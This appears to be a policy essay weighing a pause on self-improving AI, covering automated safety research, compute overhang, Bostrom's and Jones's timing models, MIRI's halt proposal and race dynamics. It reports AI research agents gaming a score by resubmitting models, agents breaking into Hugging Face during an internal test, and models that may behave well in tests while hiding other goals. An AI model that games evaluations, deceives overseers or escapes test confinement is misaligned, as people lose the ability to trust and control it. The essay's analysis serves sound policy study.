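Research on weaker models may also carry over to stronger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They worked mostly on small models, and their best methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. That is a modest increase in size, and the result gives little evidence about faults that the small models did not have.

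Whether a pause would make the outcome safer depends heavily on its terms. The Sanders and Casar pause rules out further training of models above its threshold, so researchers could continue with small models but could not apply what they learned to the frontier models that worry people most. A pause intended to help safety research would need to exempt that research, and someone would have to decide what qualified.

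### AI as a safety researcher

The same study supports a different objection, that AI may do much of the safety research and that a pause would hold back the best researchers available. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise the methods. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the small model for about 30 minutes at a time and compared their scores. A separate test, which the agents never saw, checked whether the improvement was real.

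The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. For seven of them, the experiment also included ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

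In another trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, they raised its score on an automated audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full safety training scored 72%. This trial is closer to what RSI would require, because a weaker system was correcting a stronger one.

The agents could do all this because the faults were easy to measure. They had no score to improve where there was no test. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability as the remaining problems get harder, because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

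*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague questions with no agreed way to mark the answers, which makes the results hard to measure. AI agents doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents noticed, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. The developer would then be confident that the next model was safe when it was not. More capable agents might produce better arguments, but their mistakes would be harder for people to spot.

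On balance, the study strengthens the case for a pause. People could keep using Opus 4.8, which already existed, during a pause that left released models available. If agents can do measurable safety work cheaply (about $4 an hour in this experiment, against $150 for a person), a year of pause could produce more safety work than a year did in the past. Better agents would produce still more, but developers would have to build them first, and those agents would also speed up capability research.

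### The build-up during a pause

A ban on training frontier models would not by itself stop chips from improving or researchers from finding better algorithms. Developers could use these advances all at once when the ban ended. This accumulated potential is called an "overhang". Alexander worries that a sudden leap would present people with a far more powerful system they had no experience of, whereas gradual progress lets them find faults in relatively simple systems.

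The size of the leap depends on what else stops. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, reports that in recent years the computation used to train notable frontier models grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grew about 13.5-fold a year.

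Suppose that frontier training stops for two years. When it resumes, developers immediately use everything they have accumulated and then return to the old pace:

| During the two-year pause | Leap in effective compute | Normal progress in the leap | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies add chips and improve algorithms at full speed | 182 times | 24 months | None |
| Companies add chips at full speed but stop work on algorithms | 20 times | 14 months | 10 months |
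| Total chip performance only doubles; algorithms improve threefold instead of ninefold | 6 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| Total chip performance only doubles; work on algorithms stops | 2 times | 3 months | 21 months |

In the top row, developers are as far along when the pause ends as they would have been without it, and safety researchers have gone two years without intermediate models to study.

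These figures can be combined with the earlier objection about access to models. Let P be the length of the pause in months, c the months of delay lost in the leap, and f the speed of safety research during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. The pause adds f × P months' worth of safety work but loses c months in which researchers would have continued working, so it produces a net gain only if f × P is greater than c. In the row with a sixfold leap, safety research has to run at more than a third of its normal speed. In the top row it has to run faster than normal, which might be possible if companies moved staff and computing power to safety, but that is a demanding assumption.

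It is hard to say which row is most realistic. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not use them for training, although they might still want them to run existing models. New algorithms need testing, and according to Chan and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, fewer useful ideas would accumulate during a ban on large training runs. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and a pause that stopped only large training runs would still let such agents look for better algorithms.

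There are two obvious remedies. The pause could cover research on more efficient training as well as training itself, though inspectors would find that research harder to check. Or governments could lift the pause gradually. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Such a limit could spread the 182-fold leap over another two years, though developers with large stocks of chips and tested designs would have strong reasons to oppose it. Still, the objection is mainly about how to design and end a pause, and it is a good reason to reject a short ban on training with no plan for what follows.

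### Whether researchers would use the time well

In its 2023 letter, FLI called for a six-month pause but said little about how to use the time. Alexander reports that nobody in the debate later that year defended such a pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Companies might need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, so they could comply with the letter and change almost nothing.

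Belrose expected a longer pause to go wrong in other ways. Safety researchers might have to wait months for official permission to run experiments that could also make models more capable. The decision to lift the pause might become a partisan dispute with little connection to the research. She also expected laboratories operating legally to put their effort into finding loopholes. These were predictions rather than findings, but the bills of 2026 do little to address them. For example, the end of the Sanders and Casar pause does not depend on what safety researchers have learned.

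Governments could reduce the risk of wasting a pause by funding safety research and measuring its results. Chan and colleagues propose supporting such research with prizes, tax incentives and allocations of computing power. Benchmarks like those used by Chen and colleagues would give outsiders a rough way to see whether known faults were becoming rarer. No similar measure exists for unknown faults, so a company could do well on every benchmark without being any closer to safe RSI. Researchers would therefore probably make good use of the first year or two, when there is an obvious list of things to do, but it is much less certain that they would still be doing so in the tenth year.

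### Pausing too early or too late

If better models make safety research more productive, a limited pause should come late. Alexander calls a pause just before AI becomes dangerous a "surgical pause". Safety researchers would then have the most advanced models that were still safe to study, and probably the most capable AI assistants. A pause years earlier could use up political support while researchers learned less from it.

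Knowing when to start a pause is difficult. People who favour a surgical pause accept this and recommend starting well before the danger seems close. With RSI, waiting is riskier than it was when Alexander wrote, because faster progress makes a late start more dangerous. Suppose capability doubles every year and governments take six months to stop development after the warning signs appear. Capability grows by about 41% in that time. If progress is already ten times faster, the same six months allow five doublings, and capability grows 32-fold.

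A late pause needs laws, inspectors and an agreed trigger to be in place beforehand. Waiting also gives misaligned systems more time inside the companies, with wider access to code and tests. If such a system had already influenced the safety research, nobody could fully trust the results available when the pause began.

### Time for institutions to adapt

Even if researchers solved alignment tomorrow, governments, courts and armies would still have to deal with new weapons, sudden unemployment and companies or states of unprecedented power. The Forethought paper argues that advanced AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and it uses the last century to show what that might be like.

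If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years, less than a year would have passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the decision had been made within 24 hours, it would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

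When technology advances ten times faster, people do not think ten times faster, and elections and court cases take as long as before. If people's thinking sped up too, only the dates would change. The paper compares this mismatch to living through the whole century at its normal speed with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a similar point with Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

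AI advisers could help institutions move faster, but more in some areas than in others. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both software, the two might keep pace with each other.

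The objection about new models applies less to the institutional argument than to the case for technical safety work. A legislature can write an emergency plan or protect the independence of its courts without access to the latest Claude. But institutions often act only after something has visibly gone wrong. Sanders, Khanna and Amodei all called for limits on AI development within about two months of the Hugging Face attack. The timing doesn't prove that the attack prompted them, but a pause that prevented such shocks might also reduce the pressure to prepare.

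The Forethought paper recommends preparation rather than a moratorium, and it does not claim that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress. Its argument seems to support whichever policy keeps change slow enough for people to make decisions in time, which would favour a lasting limit on pace over a complete stop followed by a rush.

### A pause now, a late pause or a permanent slowdown

A pause now would most help work that people already know how to do. Researchers could study the faults of existing models, companies could improve containment, and governments could set up inspections before the systems became harder to control. A pause now would also start before AI took over the remaining research decisions. The gains would probably shrink over time, while chips and ideas would continue to accumulate.

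A pause just before full RSI would help technical researchers more per month than an earlier one, because they could study something close to the system they were worried about. It would help institutions less, since much of the disruption might already have happened. It would work only if governments recognised the moment and acted within weeks, which would require them to have the means to do so in place beforehand.

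A permanent slowdown would avoid both the leap at the end of a pause and the need to choose the right month for one. In the earlier example with k = 1.2, ten doublings of capability took 5.8 years, but they would take ten years under a limit of one doubling a year. Most of the extra time would go to the later doublings, which would otherwise be the fastest, and researchers would have new models to study throughout.

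The slowdown is the most attractive of the three options in theory, but it needs a reliable measure of capability, which does not yet exist, and governments would have to enforce it for as long as the danger lasted. It would also allow dangerous systems to arrive eventually, even if nobody had found a way to control them. A reasonable combination would be a short pause now to develop the inspections and measurements, followed by a limit on the pace of development and the power to pause again. All of these options delay the benefits of AI, which has to count against whatever safety they gain.

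### MIRI's case for a long halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment since the early 2000s, thinks that a few extra years would not be nearly enough. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set out the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow modern AI through training and do not design its goals directly, so they cannot make it want exactly what they intend.
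2. A superintelligence with even slightly different goals would have reasons to take resources that people need and to prevent anyone from stopping it.
3. It would be capable enough to succeed, and people would die as a result.
4. Developers normally learn from failure, but here the first serious failure would be the last. Their method would have to work the first time, on a system unlike any they had tested.

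If all of this is right, testing weaker models could never provide enough assurance, so the build-up and the loss of newer models are minor concerns. MIRI suggested in a January 2024 strategy update that the problem could easily occupy several generations of researchers.

MIRI's governance team published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The parties, led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10^24 operations (a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill), track advanced chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The research ban addresses the build-up directly, and it would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the compute limit less effective. Alexander thought that a total stop might last a few decades before better hardware and algorithms made it unenforceable.

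The draft sets no end date for the halt, which would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of extinction and other catastrophes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people might reach that point by first increasing human intelligence, so that more capable researchers could work on alignment.

The weakest part of the argument is its confidence that errors in an AI's goals will be fatal. Developers' failure to control goals precisely does not show this, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that ordinary trial and error can reduce at least some faults. MIRI can reply that a model may learn to behave well in tests while keeping other goals, and the falsified transcripts at OpenAI make that reply harder to dismiss. In the 2023 debate, people interpreted chatbots' good behaviour both ways and did not settle the question. David Manheim, who took part, concluded that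 the two sides disagreed mostly about predictions and much less about values.

MIRI's condition for ending the halt depends on the same disagreement. Someone who expects trial and error to work could accept a long record of safe behaviour in gradually stronger models as grounds for ending it. On MIRI's argument, that record would not be enough evidence about the first system able to escape control. Before anyone built that system, they would need a theory that explained why it would be safe, and no such theory exists.

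## When is the cost of waiting worth paying?

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If self-improving AI would soon lead to cures for most diseases, and perhaps for ageing, a great many people would die because of even a one-year pause. This objection to a pause applies even if every country joins and researchers use the time well.

Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now makes the objection himself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die in the meantime.

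### What people would lose by waiting

Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could develop treatments that keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. He considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out any progress against accidents and infections, but it is still a guess about medicine that nobody has invented.

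The economic gains could be large too. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, against the 2% that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. He picks a high figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. At those rates, people would be 31% poorer after a five-year delay than they would have been without it. Most of them would get the money later, except those who died during the delay.

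A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might reduce, such as engineered viruses or the misuse of models that already exist.

### Medicine without self-improving AI

A moratorium on self-improving AI need not stop medical research. Scientists already use specialised AI to predict the shapes of proteins, search for drugs and read medical scans. A ban on training above 10^25 operations would not affect smaller systems, and hospitals and laboratories could keep using the large models that companies had already released.

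Bostrom doubts that this would save many lives quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But trials would also delay treatments designed by a superintelligence, at least at first. If testing is what limits medical progress, then pausing the development of AI that is better at designing treatments would lead to fewer deaths than the daily death toll suggests.

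He accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would change his conclusion. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry about the same risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does today. So someone who wants a long pause also has a good reason to fund specialised medical AI.

It is very uncertain how much of the benefit we could still get during a pause. Existing methods seem able to produce better drugs for particular diseases, but they may not be able to produce a general treatment for ageing, which accounts for most of the gain in Bostrom's calculations.

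### Could a pause become permanent?

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary moratorium could easily turn into an indefinite one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. In 2011, for example, Germany's government suspended some of its nuclear power for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

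Barnett expected the same with AI for several reasons. People mainly fear systems that hide their intentions, and nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding them. If companies had to prove safety before resuming, they might not manage it for decades. Meanwhile the overhang would grow, and politicians would become more afraid to lift the ban. People who feared for their jobs would also want to keep it, whatever happened in safety research.

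Bostrom adds that officials could keep putting off a planned restart, just as a swimmer who has decided to go in may keep putting off entering cold water because the discomfort is immediate and the pleasure comes later. The people in charge would also tend to be neither very old nor very sick, so they would personally have little to lose by waiting a few more years.

Barnett thought that the downsides of a pause would grow over time while the benefits of extra safety research shrank. As training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the ban. He feared that a pause lasting many decades would require something close to a global police state.

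Others in the debate replied that governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted anything of the kind. This is plausible, but it implies that the pause would fail, not that it would be harmless. David Manheim argued that regulators could allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe, so there were options between a total ban and no ban. Barnett himself was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm.

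His argument is strongest against a moratorium that ends only when AI is proven safe. Khanna's bill is vulnerable to it, but the Sanders and Casar pause is less so because it could end without such proof. Their ban on superintelligence would be permanent from the start.

One remedy is to make a pause expire automatically unless legislators vote to renew it. Supporters would then have to win the argument again at each renewal, but companies would know the expiry date and could stockpile chips until then.

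### A break-even formula

The trade-off is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that what matters is how many people alive today survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced AI. Let p(t) be the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if development resumes after t years, and let d be the share of living people who die each year from other causes. The expected share of people who survive to benefit is then

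V(t) = (1 − p(t)) × e^(−dt)

V is the chance that AI goes well multiplied by the share of people still alive when development resumes. If p is the risk that AI goes badly and d is the yearly death rate, waiting longer raises V as long as p is falling faster than d × (1 − p) a year.

With 62 million deaths a year among about 8.3 billion people, d is about 0.75%. If the current risk is 10%, it has to fall by about 0.68 percentage points a year for waiting to save more lives than it loses. Each percentage point of risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths, while 62 million people die during a year of waiting. The threshold is slightly lower than 62 divided by 83 because there is a 10% chance that the people who died during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

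| | Risk on resuming | Still alive on resuming | Expected share who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 100% | 0.900 |
| Five-year pause, small gain in safety | 8% | 96.3% | 0.886 |
| Five-year pause, break-even | 6.6% | 96.3% | 0.900 |
| Five-year pause, large gain in safety | 5% | 96.3% | 0.915 |

A five-year pause that cuts the risk from 10% to 8% therefore does more harm than good, while one that cuts it to 5% is worth having. Whether safety research could achieve the larger cut depends heavily on the terms of the pause. Even if the research could remove the risk completely, waiting longer than 14 years would not be worthwhile.

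These results change easily. If existing and specialised AI could prevent half of all deaths during the pause, the loss from waiting would halve, and the pause that cut the risk to 8% would come out narrowly ahead, at 0.903 to 0.900. That assumption is generous, because specialised AI could not save so many people from the first day. But even if it prevented fewer deaths, a pause would not have to reduce the risk as much to be worthwhile.

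Barnett's worry counts against pausing. If there is a chance q that the pause never ends, V has to be multiplied by 1 − q, and the pause that cuts the risk to 5% loses its advantage once q exceeds 1.6%. Barnett's 10% to 50% can't be used for q, because he was estimating the chance of a long delay that people could still reverse, not the chance that a given pause would last forever.

The formula behind the 1.6% is also flawed because it gives no value to ordinary life, and so treats a permanent ban as being as bad as extinction. People living under a ban would still have the rest of their normal lives, which a catastrophe would take away. A child killed by AI next year loses far more ordinary life than a 90-year-old who dies during a pause, but the formula counts the two losses as equal. Correcting this would favour waiting, especially if AI would extend life by only a few decades.

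The formula also treats d as constant. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, since children born later are not part of it, so each further year of waiting does more harm than the last. The formula also omits wealth, illness and catastrophes that leave survivors. The hardest number to estimate is p. Informed people put it anywhere from well below 1% to above 90%, and the formula does not help in choosing between these estimates.

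### Bostrom's calculations for people alive today

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. If people can expect 40 more years without it and 1,400 with it, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If they can expect only 60 more years with it, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure is a poor guide to what anyone should accept, because an average doesn't reflect who gets the extra years. The same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of people if the remaining 3% then lived for 1,400 years, and very few people would approve of that. Bostrom does not recommend a launch at such odds either, and he goes on to consider models in which people can wait and each added year of life matters less than the one before.

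In the first of these models, waiting lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year. His condition for waiting is the same as the one above, except that it subtracts the death rate that would remain after AI succeeded. The tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
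| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The reductions in risk are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, because most of the reduction in risk comes early. If there is hardly any progress, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

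However, the table overstates the harm of short pauses. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. Applied to today's population, that rate would mean over 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of 0.75%. The real rate starts low and climbs as people age, so 2.5% is reasonable for a wait of several decades but far too high for the next five years.

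The assumed death rate affects the result a good deal. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's equation gives no wait with a death rate of 2.5%, but a wait of 4.8 years with a rate of 0.75%. If the risk starts at 20%, the same change in death rate lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 11.4 years, though ageing would shorten the longer wait somewhat.

Other assumptions change the answer just as much. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, launching now is best in the basic model. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, launching now is best again. If extra years also bring diminishing returns, the best wait becomes 4.4 years. None of these assumptions is unreasonable, so nobody should put much weight on a single figure from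 the model.

Bostrom concludes more broadly that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like supporters of a "surgical pause" in the 2023 debate, he expects safety research to achieve the most at that late stage, which counts against stopping all progress now.

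But in Bostrom's models, the danger comes at launch. An AI already doing a company's research could cause serious harm before anyone decided to deploy it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. If development before launch is dangerous too, hurrying through it is a mistake. Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could make matters worse.

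### Attitudes to risk and money

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for getting richer. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as income rises, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). Doubling a person's income halves the benefit of an extra dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

In his first model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year that people use it. Judging by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, a year of life in the United States is worth about six times average annual consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. In the model, people should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk.

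If γ is 1, people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when incomes have risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only five, and they should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the model, so the useful result is how much a small change in the risk changes the decision.

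His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

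When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. Jones finds values of 1 or less unappealing for this question, since people would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income. But a lower risk of dying from disease can directly offset a higher risk of dying from AI, whatever γ is. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth, and a pause that kept medical progress going would give up less than the lost income suggests.

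These limits apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. On Jones's assumptions, people with a γ of 2 should accept a 10% risk rather than forgo AI for good, because 10% is well below their limit of 29%. But it may be better still to wait five years if that lowers the risk to 5%. Jones leaves out safety research and notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. His published results contained a coding error, and the corrected code, released in August 2025, gives pauses longer than zero under some assumptions.

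Spending money can also reduce the risk, with or without a pause. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that people already place on their lives. By that measure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI, even if future generations count for nothing.

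### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later, and someone who counts those lives will reach a very different answer about waiting. Bostrom himself counted them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimating that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least ten trillion potential human lives. He still put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades uses up almost none of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

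On this view, deaths during a pause still matter, but far less than what is at stake. In the break-even formula, d becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, waiting is worthwhile even if it lowers a 10% risk from AI by only 0.09 percentage points a year. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a model of this kind and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI. A long view favours patience, but it does not require waiting until the risk is zero.

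It also makes Barnett's worry more serious. A permanent ban would cut off most of the future that Bostrom describes, so it would be nearly as bad as extinction. A pause that reduces the risk from 10% to 5% would then be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 5.3%. People who care most about the distant future therefore have the strongest reason to insist on an end date or some other way out.

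Jones gets a result that seems to contradict Bostrom's. If AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk to over 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. The results differ because people who turn AI down never get the longer lives in Jones's model, but get them later in Bostrom's. A moratorium that really is temporary fits Bostrom's model, so counting future people favours waiting.

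Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets future generations aside, and readers criticised him for it. In the discussion published with the paper, one reader pointed out that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. The reader also asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Most would surely call it a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die sooner.

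Bostrom replied that he does not think only living people matter, and that he wanted to work out one part of a more complicated moral view. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. Another reader cited a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. So most people seem to care somewhat about future generations, but not nearly as much as *Astronomical Waste* would require. Giving future generations even modest weight would lengthen the waits in Bostrom's table.

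### Who may take the risk, and who may impose the wait?

A heart patient decides for himself whether to risk an operation, but a company that builds superintelligence also puts everyone else at risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says he thinks this needs permission. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, and wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He faults Bostrom for not discussing consent at all.

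Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. That is fair, but it leaves open who the patient is when people's interests differ. Bostrom reckons that the old, the sick and the poor should usually want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long.

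Old people may not want self-improving AI sooner, though. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He rightly takes this as evidence that old people value staying alive, but it also suggests that they might refuse to risk the time they have left for a better life, as the surgery in his analogy would require.

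A few developers are badly placed to make the choice for everyone, because they stand to gain profit and fame that other people will not share. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, because they do not count the loss of later generations. Even a developer who judged the odds correctly could therefore launch too early for everyone else.

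A majority that votes for a pause also imposes the delay on people who have not agreed to it. A woman with a fatal illness, for example, may lose her only chance of a cure. Democracies already make such decisions. When regulators require years of trials before approving a drug, some patients die who might have lived. Most people accept this because untested drugs would kill others. The comparison is imperfect. A drug trial usually has an end date, which a pause might not, and a dying patient can sometimes get an unapproved drug early, whereas nobody could give one patient early access to superintelligence without exposing everyone else to it.

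Imposing a risk of extinction is more serious than imposing a delay, because extinction is permanent, while voters can end a pause at the next election, though too late for those who have died in the meantime. It seems reasonable to require much broader consent for taking the risk than for delaying it. A majority that chooses delay still owes something to the people the delay will harm, most obviously funding for medical research that does not need more capable general models and a regular vote on whether to continue the pause.

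Americans appear to favour caution. After the November elections, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours reported that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, including almost 80% of Republicans. It also reported that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. It did not name the pollsters or give the sample sizes or full question wording, so the figures are better evidence of the general mood than of exact levels of support.

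Neither question is about stopping self-improving AI. Someone can want safety rules and still oppose a moratorium, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not have considered how a slowdown could affect medical research. A poll on consent would have to include both what people would gain and what they would give up, for example by asking whether they would accept a five-year delay in new treatments to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Häggström suspects that most people would find the question absurd if pollsters offered them a life of a thousand years in return for some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

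American polls also leave out most of the people affected, as would a vote in Congress. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years shorter in the poorest countries than in the richest, and Jones's model implies that people with low incomes should accept more risk for growth. People in poor countries might prefer a shorter pause than Americans would, or they might object to American companies taking the risk at all.

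## Is a pause still desirable if rivals do not join?

The last two sections were about a pause that everyone joins. Even if such a pause is worth having, one that only a few join may do harm. If American companies stop and Chinese companies carry on, dangerous AI may arrive almost as soon as it would have anyway. People then gain little time, and the developers who paused lose some or all of their lead.

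### How a partial pause could backfire

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to FLI's 2023 letter, objects that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, so other countries would go on building large models and the United States would fall behind. In 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made much the same argument against a ban on superintelligence. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

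Falling behind would hurt the United States, but whether it would make the world less safe depends on who pauses. Companies that volunteer to pause are probably the ones most worried about safety, which would leave development to less cautious companies.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends only on who finishes first. The risk is 5% if a careful developer does and 20% if one of its rivals does. If the careful developer has a 60% chance of finishing first, the total risk is 11%. If pausing cuts its own risk to 2% but lowers its chance of finishing first to 20%, the total risk rises to 16.4%. In this example, the pause lowers the total risk only if the careful developer keeps more than a 50% chance of finishing first.

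It is less obvious that a country that pauses is more careful than one that doesn't, because a national law stops careful and careless companies alike. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says American laboratories must stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But he was talking about models that people use in cyberattacks, so his remark is little evidence that Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to lose control of their systems, and the Hugging Face attack came from an American company.

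### What a leader's pause does to its followers

Followers can learn a great deal from a leader by reading its published methods, hiring experienced staff and training their own models on its outputs. This helps them reach the leader's level much more than it helps them go beyond it. If the leader stops, its followers would probably slow down as they approach its level.

That would limit the damage from a one-sided pause, though the leader might have lost its whole lead by then. The leader would also have to stop publishing better training methods, or it would help others overtake it. Self-improving AI weakens this reply further, because a follower whose own agents do good research has less need to copy anyone.

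A leader can also use part of its lead for safety work. A country that is 12 months ahead could pause for six and still be ahead, even if nobody else slowed down. But it can use those months only once, and they become more valuable as growth speeds up. In the earlier growth example with k = 1.2, six months of growth amounts to a little over half a doubling of capability at the second doubling and nearly two at the tenth. The leader would therefore give up the most by pausing at the late stage, when Bostrom expects safety research to achieve the most.

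The remaining reply is that winning the race may not give a government any advantage. If it can't control the superintelligence it builds, its own citizens are in as much danger as its rival's. Both sides may therefore have less reason to race than they think, though this doesn't make it wise for one to stop alone, since the rival's system could get out of control too.

### A game between two states

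Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to work out when a state would stop for purely selfish reasons. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each decides once whether to race or pause, and one of them then builds superintelligence. If it stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, coming second is as good as winning, and if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1 because the harm from a catastrophe may exceed the benefit of winning.

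A state that races and wins loses control 15% of the time, while one that pauses and wins never does. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. A state's expected payoff is

U = p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

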